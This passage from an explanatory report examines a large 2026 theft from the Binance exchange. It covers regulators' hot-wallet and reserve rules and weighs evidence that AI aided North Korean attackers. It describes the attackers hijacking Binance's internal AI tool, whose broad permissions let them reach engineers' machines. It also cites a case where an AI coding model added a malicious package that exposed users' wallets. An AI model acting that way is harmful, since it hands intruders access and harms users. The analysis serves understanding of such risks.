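The thieves took about 3.9% of the assets in custody. Hong Kong's limit would have roughly halved the largest possible loss, but Binance could have met Japan's limit and still lost the same amount on 29 October. Under a strict limit, staff have to refill the hot wallets from cold storage more often. Each refill makes customers wait and gives attackers another transaction to tamper with, which is how they stole Bybit's coins.

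The three governments also require reserves against theft. Japan requires an exchange to hold its own coins, matching the kind and amount of customers' coins in its hot wallets. Under that rule, Binance would have had the full $6.34 billion in replacement coins ready, instead of having to buy about $1.3 billion worth after the theft. Hong Kong requires insurance or set-aside funds that cover everything in hot wallets. South Korea requires cover for only 5% of hot-wallet holdings, or about $320 million for the amount stolen from Binance.

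A reserve protects customers but does not make theft less likely, so regulators also need rules on security. In April 2026, six months before the Binance theft, Japan's Financial Services Agency published a policy for strengthening cybersecurity at crypto exchanges.

### The United States and the European Union

American regulators looked first at banks. iTnews' *Binance hack prompted US regulators to check in on bank systems* reports that they checked in on banks' systems for signs of unusual behaviour after the theft. This was a precaution, not a new rule. Banks don't usually keep large amounts of crypto in hot wallets, but attackers could use the same fake recruiters and tampered downloads to get into their payment systems.

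The GENIUS Act, a US law that President Trump signed in July 2025, before the theft, will require issuers of dollar stablecoins to be technically able to freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order. It takes effect by January 2027 at the latest. It would not have made Tether or Circle freeze tokens faster on 29 October, because both could already do so and acted before any court had ruled.

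In the European Union, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to exchanges since the end of 2024. A company that holds customers' coins under a MiCA licence must compensate them for losses that are its fault, up to what the coins were worth when they were lost. For those customers, the kind of compensation Binance pledged on 30 October would be a legal duty. Because the coins are valued at the time of the loss, a customer who lost one bitcoin on 29 October and was compensated in cash on 1 December would get about $76,000, enough to buy 1.25 bitcoin at that day's lower price.

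A separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires licensed exchanges to report a major security incident within 24 hours of learning about it. The report goes to the regulator, so customers may still have to wait for the company to tell them what happened.

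## Whether AI made the theft faster or easier

Little evidence supports the many reports in November 2026 that treated the Binance theft as an example of AI speeding up cyberattacks. AI appears twice in Binance's account, both times on the victim's side. An engineer downloaded malware while looking for an AI coding tool, and the attackers later misused an AI tool that belonged to Binance. The attackers very probably used AI for some of their work, as most programmers now do, but nobody has published evidence that the theft depended on it.

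Reports often merge four claims that have very different support.

| Claim | Main source | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| An AI product served as bait in June | Binance | Strong, though other popular software could have served as well |
| The attackers used Binance's internal AI tool in October | Binance | Fairly strong, but unconfirmed by outsiders |
| The attackers used AI of their own | Outside experts, mostly speaking generally | Plausible, with no direct evidence |
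| AI agents ran the laundering | Speculation based on its speed | Weak, since Elliptic looked for signs and found none |

### The AI coding tool as bait

In June, the engineer downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew. Homebrew contains no AI, and he wanted it only to install an AI coding tool.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were "Vibe Coding"* (Landymore, 2026) goes much further. Vibe coding means having an AI write software from plain-language instructions. Binance describes one engineer installing a tool and doesn't blame the theft on AI-written code. The attackers' lasting gain from June was knowing who the engineer's colleagues were, and they would have learned this even if he had been installing a text editor.

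North Korean hackers also used other bait against Binance, which lists browser extensions, fake video conferencing apps and infected software packages among the 57 suspected attempts it stopped in 2026. AI coding tools may be especially good bait now, because new ones appear constantly and developers are keen to try them. If so, the AI boom helps attackers a little even if they never use AI themselves.

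One article's mention of a second AI product seems to be a mistake. Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* (2026) describes the malware from the September job interview as "disguised as a coding assistant". Other accounts of the same report describe a coding test or assignment, which is normal in a programmer's job interview and fits the rest of the story better.

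### Binance's internal AI tool

The compromise of the internal tool is more serious. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. On 20 October, the attackers used the tool and the computer they had hijacked in September to gain control of two wallet engineers' machines.

Constantin opens her 4 November article by saying that the attackers used the tool to take control of Binance's wallets, but the details further down show that they still needed stolen credentials and a malicious script to use the signing service nine days later. Nothing in the article suggests that the AI tool approved a transfer or accessed a key.

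Companies give AI tools access to their code, documents and internal systems because the tools can't do much useful work without it. That access also makes the tools valuable to intruders. Someone who has taken over an employee's computer can often use an AI tool with that employee's permissions and, if those permissions are too broad, reach systems they couldn't have reached from the computer alone.

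If a model found a weakness or worked out a route that the attackers would have missed, AI made the theft easier in a new way. But if the attackers only used the tool's permission to change things on other people's machines, an ordinary administration program with the same permission would have done just as well. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, mentions an overly broad deployment permission among the attack's conventional elements. That suggests the attackers benefited from the tool's access rather than its intelligence, though Segal was commenting from outside the investigation.

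Segal considers the victim's own AI tool, rather than the attacker's use of AI, the only new thing about the attack. He told the newspaper that security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI models but have looked much less at what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. His company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so he benefits from public worry about fake interviews, but he has no obvious commercial reason to play down the attackers' use of AI.

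There had been smaller cases in which a victim's own AI let attackers in. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, describes one from April. Anthropic's Claude Opus model helped write a change to an automated crypto trading program, and the change added a malicious package linked to a North Korean group. Because the AI chose that package, hackers gained access to users' wallets without having to hijack the model. The entry is an AI-generated summary of a news report, so its details may be unreliable.

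Binance is the only source for what happened on 20 October, but its account is fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent a failure in its own software. If Binance kept records of the requests that staff accounts sent to the tool, and stored them where the attackers could not erase them, they would show what the attackers asked it to do. The outside firms reviewing Binance's security could settle much of this question by examining those records.

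### Whether the attackers used AI of their own

The main source for this claim is *North Korea's Hackers Supercharge Crypto Heists With AI Skills* (Kim, 2026), a Bloomberg story of 2 November that Insurance Journal republished. It reports that AI helps TraderTraitor find rich crypto businesses to attack. Park Seong-su, a researcher at the security firm Zscaler, told Kim that AI tools had made such skills much easier to acquire and these operations much faster.

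Park was describing a trend, and the experts inferred that it applied to Binance from the growing complexity and precision of recent attacks. In *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, a summary of the Bloomberg story for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) says that the use of AI is unconfirmed. Complexity is weak evidence of AI use because the group had carried out complex thefts before, including the one from Bybit in February 2025, when AI agents were far less capable.

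The group's small size is a better reason to suspect the hackers used AI. Kim reports that TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members. The Binance campaign needed people to pose as recruiters, write malware, study an unfamiliar signing system and prepare transfers on at least ten blockchains. A dozen people could do all that over five months, but AI would save them a lot of time. But TraderTraitor could also have borrowed some of North Korea's thousands of other hackers.

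In November 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that UNC4899, another name for TraderTraitor, had used Google's Gemini model to write code and research ways of exploiting software. Since the group was already using AI, and the models were much better a year later, it very likely made some use of AI in the Binance campaign. But this evidence doesn't show which steps AI helped with or how much.

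#### The fake interview

The job interview has attracted the most speculation about AI. Binance wrote that a supposed human resources representative interviewed the engineer on live video and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. Landymore reports that Binance called this more advanced than earlier approaches. He suggests that AI might have made the pictures but says this is unclear.

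According to Landymore, the second interview took place by text, but Constantin mentions a video call with the supposed chief executive. If it was by text, a language model or anyone with decent English could have written the executive's side of the conversation. If it was by video, the attackers could have used a deepfake, a face or voice generated by software, or put an accomplice in front of the camera.

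North Korean hackers seem to use deepfakes. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) lists deepfakes and automated searches for weaknesses among the methods North Korean groups used in thefts earlier this year. But researchers also told Bloomberg that hackers in recent attacks had met their targets face to face, which would reduce the need for deepfakes.

*How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) cites figures from Pindrop, which sells protection against voice and video fraud. North Koreans made up one in 343 job applicants to Pindrop's customers last year and one in 47 this year, a sevenfold rise that Pindrop's chief executive connects with cheap AI tools. These applicants sought jobs under false names, whereas the Binance attackers posed as the employer. The rise may also reflect better detection by Pindrop. The figures do show that faking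 a professional identity has become easier, which would also help a fake recruiter.

Another case shows that AI use is a poor guide to the size of a theft. In April, North Korean hackers used AI-generated messages and impersonations to deceive employees of Zerion, a crypto wallet company, and took about $100,000, according to the OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026). The Binance attackers took about 63,000 times as much, largely because they reached a service that could sign transactions worth billions of dollars.

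#### Methods from before capable AI

Almost every step of the Binance attack has a precedent. The Block, a crypto news site, reported in July 2022 that the Ronin thieves had got in by sending an engineer a fake job offer. That theft took place in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

*North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft*, which TRM Labs published before the Binance theft, describes how such thefts usually happen. A fake recruiter sends an infected coding test, the attackers steal credentials, and they then make withdrawals with valid signatures. TRM Labs concluded that the methods "were refined, not reinvented". That sequence would fairly describe the Binance theft if the internal AI tool and the EIP-7702 delegation were added.

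Segal similarly says that none of the conventional steps "required a model". He is right, but AI can still speed up a step that doesn't require it. People wrote convincing fake job offers in 2022, but with AI in 2026 they can write a hundred in an afternoon. The precedents show that North Korea could have robbed Binance without AI, but they can't show that it did.

AI could have helped the attackers most in learning how Binance's signing service worked, which is the part of the theft outsiders know least about. Between 20 and 29 October, the attackers had to understand the service well enough to make it accept false requests. AI coding tools are good at explaining unfamiliar code, and nine days is a short time to master another company's payment system. But the attackers could have learned some of this earlier, and skilled people have understood unfamiliar systems in that time without such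 help.

The lack of public evidence counts only slightly against the claim that AI made the theft faster or easier, because direct evidence may be hard to find. An attacker who asks a model for help on his own computer leaves no trace of it at the victim's company, and these attackers destroyed their tools as they went. Surviving malware might still contain signs that a model wrote it, or an AI company might find accounts that the hackers used, as Google did in 2025.

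### One new wallet every 25 seconds

The laundering involved a new wallet every 25 seconds, which led some people to suspect AI agents, programs in which a model decides what to do next. Elliptic examined the transfers and found no evidence that an AI agent was making decisions. According to Radar Digital, Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson said the laundering was clearly automated but consistent with conventional programs.

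A conventional program can easily work at that rate. It can generate a private key and the matching address in a fraction of a second, without anybody's permission. The program can then repeat a simple list of steps:

1. Take the next new address from a list.
2. Send it a preset amount.
3. Wait a set time and check that the payment went through.
4. If it failed, try again.

One new wallet every 25 seconds is slow for software. Starting from one address, a program could double the number of addresses each round by sending half the coins at each to a new one. After 13 rounds there would be 8,192 addresses, more than the roughly 7,700 that Elliptic found on Tron. At one minute a round, this would take 13 minutes.

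The rate is close to what people could manage by hand. If each of the 40,000 transactions took a person one minute, a team with eight people working at all times could have made them all in three and a half days. The busiest hour on Tron, with 1,300 transactions, would have needed about 22 people. A program is a much more likely explanation, but the comparison shows that making transactions at this rate requires little intelligence.

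The details of the transfers fit this explanation. Besides the regular intervals and preset amounts, 蕃新聞's *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026) reports that the programs retried failed operations blindly. An agent that could read the error would probably have changed something before trying again. New techniques appeared in stages every few hours, and the pattern of pauses resembled working hours. This looks like people adjusting their scripts, leaving them to run and stopping work for the day.

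The rate is also a misleading measure of how fast the money moved, because the rapid transfers involved thousands of wallets but only a small part of the money. On Tron, each dollar changed hands about nine times on average, but the 18,270 stolen bitcoin sat in 19 addresses. Another nine addresses seem to have held 89% of the stolen ether, with about 68,700 ether spread over some 850 smaller ones. At end-of-October prices, the 19 bitcoin addresses and nine large ether addresses contained roughly $2.6 billion, or four-fifths of what the thieves still held.

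Elliptic's finding covers only the period up to 07:30 UTC on 2 November, before the thieves began moving most of their ether. It also concerns only decisions made while the programs were running. A launderer could have asked an AI model to write the scripts, and the blockchain records would look the same. If the thieves had already passed the coins to Chinese launderers, as some researchers believe, even clear signs of AI in the laundering would reveal little about how the thieves robbed Binance.

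Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Sabin that the transfers in the theft were too frequent for a person to have approved them, so a computer must have. He is surely right, but this is evidence that the theft was automated, not that it used AI. The attackers had rehearsed twice on test wallets, which suggests they were checking a program with fixed steps before using it on Binance.

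### How the theft became an example of AI hacking

Press reports connected the theft with AI before anyone outside the investigation knew how the attackers had got in. On 30 October Bernardo Brites, the payments executive, told Reuters, in a story carried by The Korea Times, that hacks were becoming very hard to counter because "AI can find vulnerabilities faster than you can fix them". He may be right about the industry, but Binance's account of this theft, published four days later, gives no sign that an AI discovered a software flaw.

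Two days later, The Korea Daily explicitly labeled the theft as AI hacking in *AI hacking — FBI Blames North Korea for $8 Billion Crypto Heist* (2026). The article offers no evidence that AI played a part at Binance. It moves from the theft to data leaks in South Korea, then quotes two professors on how AI helps attackers in general. The $8 billion in the headline is also wrong. The text gives the loss as more than $6 billion, or about 8.15 trillion won, and the headline writer seems to have confused the currencies.

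Headlines on the Bloomberg story also became more certain as other outlets retold it. Constantin's headline for The Next Web says the hackers "used AI", while her first sentence says they "may be using" it. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) has a similarly definite headline, but its text says "may be helping". Both articles convey the uncertainty accurately in the text, but many people read only the headline.

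| Report | Date | What it connects with AI | Its evidence about Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Korea Times, from Reuters | 30 October | Hacking in general | None |
| Sabin | 31 October | What North Korea's hackers might do with AI | Speed and automation |
| The Korea Daily | 1 November | The theft, by its headline | None |
| Kim | 2 November | TraderTraitor's choice of targets | Experts' general assessment |
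| Constantin | 2 November | The theft, by its headline | The same assessment, marked as unconfirmed |
| Landymore | 5 November | The bait and the internal tool | Binance's report |
| The Jerusalem Post | 13 November | The internal tool | Binance's report, as Segal reads it |

All seven articles name Binance, but only the last two discuss AI that Binance itself had reported. In both cases, the victim was using the AI or wanted to use it.

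### The wider rise in AI-assisted attacks

Evidence unrelated to the Binance theft shows that AI-assisted attacks increased that autumn. CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November of a marked rise in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap AI models. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of those breaches may have involved AI, although one break-in at a shared supplier can also produce many reports.

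The Japanese count ended almost two weeks before the Binance theft, so the theft cannot have contributed to it. The increase also provides little evidence of how the attackers robbed Binance, because their campaign began in June, three months before the rise that the British agency described.

The agency also said that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This supports a moderate version of the argument about Binance, that AI could have let the same hackers prepare more false identities and try more engineers for the same money. If AI makes each attempt cheaper, exchanges can expect more of them. But without comparable counts for earlier years, nobody can tell whether 57 blocked attempts in 2026 is unusually high for Binance.

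The attack on Binance was not especially fast before its final evening. The attackers took about five months, including at least 20 days to get from the fake interview in September to the wallet engineers' machines. By contrast, some attackers have gained control of companies' cloud systems in less than three hours, according to a Microsoft finding cited by The Korea Daily. The Binance attackers may have waited out of caution, but nothing in their timetable suggests that AI sped them up.

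The amount stolen doesn't show how much AI contributed either, because it depended on how much Binance kept in its hot wallets. The same methods, with the same use of AI, would have yielded far less from an exchange with $50 million in its hot wallets. Nor can this theft show whether AI is making attacks easier, because it was a single attack by one of the world's most experienced hacking groups. Researchers need to compare many attacks, including failed ones, to see whether less skilled groups now succeed where they used to fail.
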